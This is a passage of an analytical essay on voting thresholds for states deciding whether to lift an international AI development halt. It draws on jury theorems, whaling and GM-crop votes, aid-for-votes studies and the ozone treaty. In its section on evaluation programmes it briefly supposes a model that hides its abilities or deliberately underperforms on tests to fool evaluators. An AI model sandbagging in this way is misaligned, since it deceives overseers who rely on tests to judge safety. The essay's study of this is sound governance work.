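The whaling and crop votes both deadlocked, with opposite results. When whaling nations can't get three-quarters of the votes, the ban continues. When EU states can't reach a qualified majority for or against a crop, the Commission may authorise it, and by 2015 the EU had approved 61 crops for import. Mühlböck and Tosun therefore regard an abstention as a soft form of approval. In both systems, the rule for a failed vote mattered more than the scientists' advice. An AI halt with equally rigid members would probably continue or end according to its default rule, whatever the evidence on safety.

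In 2015 the EU partly got around the deadlock by letting each state ban the cultivation of an authorised crop on its own territory. Austria can keep a crop out of its fields without stopping Spain from growing it. This option would be much less useful for AI, because a state that voted against resuming could ban large training runs at home and still suffer from a catastrophe that began abroad.

### Aid and votes in the Security Council

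The UN Security Council has fifteen members, like the group in the running example. Five are permanent and have a veto. The other ten serve two-year terms, so researchers can compare how donors treat the same country when it is on the Council and when it is not.

Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker made this comparison in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). When a country joined the Council, its US aid rose by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent. The increase began around the time the country was elected and disappeared when its term ended. It was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when a vote would be worth more. Other researchers found that temporary members also got more loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

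These studies show that a seat is valuable, but as Dippel points out, they don't show that anyone bought a vote. A donor might pay more attention to countries that have become prominent. Most recorded votes in the Council are also unanimous, so votes vary too little for aid to explain much.

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* comes closer by using data on how members voted between 1960 and 2015. American allies received more direct aid from the United States when they voted with it, while less friendly countries received IMF loans instead. The Journal of Politics blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies* suggests this is because an American government could become unpopular at home if people found out it was paying hostile governments for their votes. If that is right, anyone checking a vote on AI for bribery would have to look beyond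 direct aid.

Aid and votes could be linked even if aid does not buy votes. Carter and Stone (2010) note that donors may prefer to give money to countries that already share their views, and those countries would have voted the same way without it. The timing of aid to temporary Council members makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because a country does not suddenly start to agree with Washington when it joins.

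The unanimity is itself a reason for caution, because fifteen yes votes in the Security Council often mean that diplomats settled the matter beforehand and dropped any proposal that would have failed. EU ministers do much the same on most subjects, though genetically modified crops are an unusual exception. A 15–0 vote to lift an AI halt would probably also follow long bargaining, and the count would not show what anyone had traded for it.

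### Why did the ozone treaty respond to evidence?

The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Measurements over Antarctica soon established that chlorine from these chemicals was causing the loss. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

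The treaty made such changes easy. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The new limits bind every party without another ratification. The parties have always reached consensus, so there are no close votes from which to estimate how well each state judged the evidence.

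Interests were changing at the same time as the evidence. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and it expected to sell substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their conversion. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to set up the fund. It's hard to say how much of the response was due to the science and how much to the falling cost of following it. Probably neither would have been enough alone, because governments had no reason to replace CFCs without the science, and many would have resisted without substitutes, as some European ones had before 1987.

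Whaling had no such convergence. Better surveys could show that a population had recovered, but they couldn't remove Britain's objection to killing whales, and nobody invented a substitute that would satisfy both sides. Genetically modified crops divide governments similarly. An AI halt might be more like the ozone case if a technical advance made powerful AI both safer and profitable for most countries, or more like whaling if the remaining dispute was about who should control such AI or whether anyone should build it.

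The ozone parties were also tightening restrictions, whereas a vote to lift a halt would remove one. When they relaxed a restriction, national interests were easier to see. Rich countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, an ozone-damaging pesticide, in 2005. The United States asked for exemptions for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and the other parties granted them. The chemical was as harmful as before, but American growers said they had no affordable alternative, and the treaty allowed exemptions on those grounds.

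A vote on AI would also have higher stakes than any of these. An island that sold its whaling vote for about a million dollars a year risked almost nothing. Selling a vote on human survival would be reckless at any price, but a government that thought the fears about AI were exaggerated might still take the money.

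## Could better evidence or a different procedure restore the argument?

The jury-theorem argument for a threshold fails when states share evidence, copy one another, differ in competence or vote in their own interests. Each repair below addresses one or two of these problems. Shared evidence is the most serious because it limits what any vote can establish. Counting votes differently cannot remove that limit, although more evidence might.

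### A second evaluation programme

In the running example, evidence that points to "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by at most 4.5, which limits the posterior to 82 percent. If a second programme of the same quality also points to "safe", and its errors are unrelated to the first's, it multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. That brings them to 20.25 to 1, or the 95.3 percent given earlier.

After governments vote twelve to three based on one body of evidence, the posterior probability is 80 percent. Adding every other government to the vote could raise it by about two percentage points, while a clear result from the second programme could raise it by fifteen.

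| Results | Posterior | How often, if resuming is safe | How often, if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme: "safe" | 82% | 90% | 20% |
| Two programmes: both "safe" | 95% | 81% | 4% |
| Two programmes: one "safe", one "danger" | 36% | 18% | 32% |
| Three programmes: all "safe" | 99% | 73% | 1% |
| Three programmes: two "safe", one "danger" | 72% | 24% | 10% |

If the two programmes disagree, the states are less confident than they were at the start that ending the halt is safe, because in this example an alarming result is stronger evidence than a reassuring one. Requiring reassuring results from both programmes also means that the halt continues needlessly in 19 percent of safe cases, compared with 10 percent when only one programme is used.

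These figures assume that someone reads the results perfectly. Suppose instead that fifteen states with a competence of 0.6 hold a separate ballot on each programme's evidence. Two votes of twelve to three would give a posterior of 94.4 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take fourteen votes on both ballots, which would almost never happen. With 101 states, 57 votes on each ballot would be enough, and both ballots would reach that in about half of safe cases. So extra voters help again once the evidence is good enough to justify the required confidence.

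### How separate could two programmes be?

If the correlation between the two programmes' results, given the true answer, is above about 0.017, their agreement no longer justifies 95 percent confidence.

Two programmes that tested the same models with similar methods would probably far exceed this. Suppose half of each programme's falsely reassuring results come from a flaw that fools both at once, such as a model that hides its abilities. The posterior after both programmes agreed would then be 88 percent. Adding more programmes with the same flaw could never raise it above 91 percent, even if they all agreed. The parties would also find it hard to measure how often evaluators err together about catastrophic risks, because the most important errors would be discovered only in a catastrophe.

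Programmes that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer errors. Finke sketches several tests that a treaty might use. Paid testers could try to make a system produce harmful output. Researchers could try to list all the concepts that a model uses in its internal computations and explain its outputs from them, or try to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements. A model that deliberately did badly on tests might fool the paid testers, but researchers who examined its computations would have some chance of noticing. However, there is no agreed way to turn research on a model's computations into a pass-or-fail condition, and many AI developers treat provable safety as unattainable. Finke considers none of these tests sufficient alone.

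A record of few accidents during the halt would be another kind of evidence, drawn from ordinary use. Finke regards it as weak, because the good behavior of restricted models wouldn't show that unrestricted ones would behave well. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also stage incidents.

All these programmes would still share one source of error, because during a halt they could study only models trained within its limits. If larger models behave differently, every programme could be wrong for that reason.

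A halt agreement could at least encourage states to run their own tests and bring the results to the vote. Juries don't have this option, since Dietrich and List note that jurors must by law ignore any evidence they find outside the courtroom. Computational Model Library's *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* describes a simulation in which equal representation can help a jury when different groups have different information. By the same reasoning, admitting a state with its own laboratory would improve the vote more than admitting one that relies on its neighbours' reports.

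### Weighting votes by competence

Condorcet assumed that all voters were equally competent, but a state with a large testing institute probably judges AI better than a state without one. When competence varies and votes are independent, the best rule gives better judges more weight. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit this finding to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush (1982) and to Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman (1984), among others. If a state votes correctly with probability p, its vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). The state's yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by p/(1 − p), and adding the logarithms of these factors is equivalent to multiplying the factors themselves.

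Suppose the United States and China each have a competence of 0.8, and the other thirteen states have 0.6. Each of the two powers then counts for about 3.4 ordinary states. For 95 percent confidence, the rule works like this:

| Votes of the two powers | Yes votes needed from the other 13 | Total yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 7 | 9 |
| One yes, one no | 11 | 12 |
| Both no | no number is enough | – |

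Nine votes can therefore end the halt if they include both powers, while thirteen votes cannot if both powers are opposed.

To use this rule, the parties must know each state's competence and be sure that its vote reflects the evidence. The United States and China may know the most about AI, but they also have some of the strongest interests in the result. If both were partisans for resuming, their votes should count for nothing. A seven-to-six vote to resume among the others would then justify only 60 percent confidence, but the weighted rule would still end the halt.

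The formula also gives a negative weight to any state that is right less than half the time, so its yes vote counts against resuming. No government would sign a treaty on those terms. In practice, states would negotiate the weights, which would probably reflect each state's power more than its judgment.

### Rules for correlated votes

Weighting votes by each state's competence doesn't correct for errors that states share, but Pivato reviews several rules designed to do so. Owen argued in 1986 that when voters fall into groups whose members err together, an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one. In the earlier example of seven states in an American-led bloc and eight independent states, the bloc would cast a single vote. At a competence of 0.6, all nine votes would then have to be yes for 95 percent confidence. The parties would have to know which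 states copy others, and members of the bloc would have good reason to hide it.

Shapley and Grofman found that, with some patterns of correlation, a rule can be more reliable than majority voting even though an extra yes vote sometimes changes the result from yes to no. For example, suppose there are four evaluation programmes, and half of each one's falsely reassuring results come from a flaw that affects all four at once. If all four report "safe", the posterior probability of safety is 87 percent. If three report "safe" and one reports danger, it is 99 percent, because the dissent rules out the common flaw. This would be absurd as a voting rule, because a state that wanted to resume might have to vote no.

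In 2011, Kaniovski and Zaigraev showed that in one special model, a suitable voting threshold cancels out the effect of correlation. To use this result, the parties would need to know that the model fitted them and what levels of competence and correlation to put into it.

A guarantee that requires less information is too weak to help fifteen states. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) restates this guarantee from Ladha's work, which requires only the voters' average competence and the correlations between pairs of voters. At a competence of 0.6 with no correlation, it ensures only that a simple majority of the fifteen is right at least 38 percent of the time, when the true figure is 79 percent. For 101 states it ensures 81 percent, but this falls to 41 percent if the correlation is 0.05.

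Pivato's own theorem covers a wide family of rules, including majorities, medians and averages. It requires each voter's expected vote to point to the truth, and the average covariance of voters' errors to shrink to zero as the group grows. Neighbours' errors can still be strongly correlated. If only neighbours' errors are correlated, the covariance condition holds as long as the average number of neighbours per voter grows more slowly than the group.

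States that share the same evidence don't meet the condition on covariance. In the running example, if resuming is unsafe, the covariance between any two states' votes is 0.0064, which is small but stays the same however many states join. The theorem also describes what happens as groups grow without limit, but there are fewer than 200 states to admit.

States could instead report probabilities, which Pivato's framework also allows. Suppose each of fifteen states reports a 60 percent chance that resuming is safe. If each has its own independent evidence, the combined evidence justifies 99.8 percent confidence, so the average of the reports is far too low. If all have read the same evidence equally well, the average of 60 percent is correct. Someone who combines the reports therefore has to know how much of the evidence behind them is shared.

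### Asking states how the others will vote

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that gets some of this information from the voters. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore receives more votes than people predicted, so the method selects it.

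For a halt, suppose well-publicised tests are so reassuring that 60 percent of states would vote yes even if resuming were unsafe, and 90 percent would if it were safe. All the states know these figures and initially consider safe and unsafe equally likely. If resuming is unsafe, about nine of the fifteen will vote yes. Each of those nine thinks resuming is probably safe and predicts that 78 percent of states will vote yes. The other six predict 66 percent. On average the fifteen states expect eleven yes votes, so nine is surprisingly few, and the method's result is that resuming is unsafe, even though a majority voted to resume.

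The method can therefore correct a majority that has given too much weight to widely known evidence, as long as other states know something more, but it can't help when the evidence misleads everyone. If all fifteen states have read the same file and have no other evidence, their predictions add no information about whether the file is right, and the limit of 82 percent remains.

Interested states could also easily manipulate this method. If three of the nine yes voters predicted that nobody would vote yes, the average prediction would fall below nine, and the method would approve resuming. Using the median prediction would make this harder, though partisans could still add their own yes votes. Prelec had earlier proposed a payment scheme that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but no plausible payment would matter to a government that wanted to win an AI race.

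The method might fail even if the diplomats were honest. If they had already asked about each other's views, their predictions would match the result, and no answer would be surprisingly popular.

### Separating the finding from the consent

Another repair is to ask experts whether resuming is safe and ask states whether they agree to resume. Finke's expert council could answer the first question, and the states would vote only after it reported. A government that accepted the council's finding but disliked the level of risk could then vote no without misrepresenting its beliefs about safety.

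Experts with time to study the evidence would probably read it much better than fifteen foreign ministries. Arrhenius and Markström model this trade-off between numbers and preparation. Suppose a person's competence starts at 0.5 and rises steadily with study, and the budget covers a fixed total amount of study time. If one person using all of it would reach 0.8, three people sharing it would reach only 0.6 each, and their majority would be right 65 percent of the time. In their model, three people do better than one at every budget only if working together makes each of them learn more than three times as fast. A panel of specialists might get some of that speedup, because each can rule out mistakes that the others would miss.

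If nine experts each read evidence correctly 90 percent of the time, their majority vote would match the ideal reading 99.9 percent of the time. With only one programme to read, the panel could still justify no more than 82 percent confidence in safety. If it had two independent programmes, it would find both reassuring in 81 percent of safe cases, which would justify about 95 percent confidence. Fifteen states voting on the same evidence would almost never reach that level.

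The appointments could undo this advantage. Suppose governments placed four experts on the panel who would always find that resuming was safe. When the evidence was alarming, the panel would then approve resumption if just one of the other five misread it, which would happen 41 percent of the time. With one programme, a finding of "safe" would give a posterior of 64 percent instead of 82. If each government named an expert, the panel could reproduce the national interests it was supposed to remove. Choosing experts by reputation would avoid some of this, but many of the best qualified work or have worked for AI developers.

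Ministers would also have to decide how far to trust the finding. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case can now exist without anyone understanding it well, partly because AI can write text that only looks coherent. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, reason with it and make predictions from it, and that they record what they do not understand.

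Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they have not yet given their tests to decision-makers. If the method worked, it would make states more competent readers and might help them spot a weak finding, but it would not supply the missing evidence.

States could still refuse consent after a favourable finding, as the whaling commission did when it declined to adopt the procedure its scientists had unanimously recommended. At least everyone could then see that they were refusing for some reason other than the panel's finding. But the consent vote would no longer have a correct answer, so a jury theorem could not determine its threshold.

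### Other reasons for a threshold

The parties might require a large majority because they need governments to carry out the decision. Finke expects a treaty to raise its compute limit in stages, so someone would still have to inspect data centres after a vote to relax the halt. This is a good reason to require the consent of the states that would do the work. It supports naming those states more than requiring a certain number of votes, since twelve votes would be of little use if the three missing states had most of the chips. A government's willingness to enforce a decision also does not show that the decision is safe.

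The need for enforcement also counts against setting the threshold too high. Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations and would be more likely to break a treaty that left them too little control. Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If several powerful states thought the halt had served its purpose but could not win the vote, they might leave, and the halt could end without the vote reaching the threshold.

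Legitimacy is a reason to give more people a say, because everyone would be exposed to a catastrophe. It could justify admitting states with no AI industry, or requiring the yes votes to represent most of the world's population. It is harder to justify a particular threshold, such as two-thirds or four-fifths, on the same grounds. People may object to bearing the risk of resuming without their consent, but people waiting for new medicines could make the same objection to the halt, and a unanimity rule would satisfy only the first group.

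The parties can set a threshold that protects against a bloc if they can estimate the bloc's size. Suppose they fear that six of the fifteen states will vote to resume whatever the evidence. To ensure that the six can't win without a majority of the other nine, the threshold must be eleven. But if the six all vote yes and the other nine split five to four, the posterior is only 60 percent, even if those nine judge independently. The same threshold also lets any five states keep the halt in place, which gives more power to a bloc that would never vote to resume.
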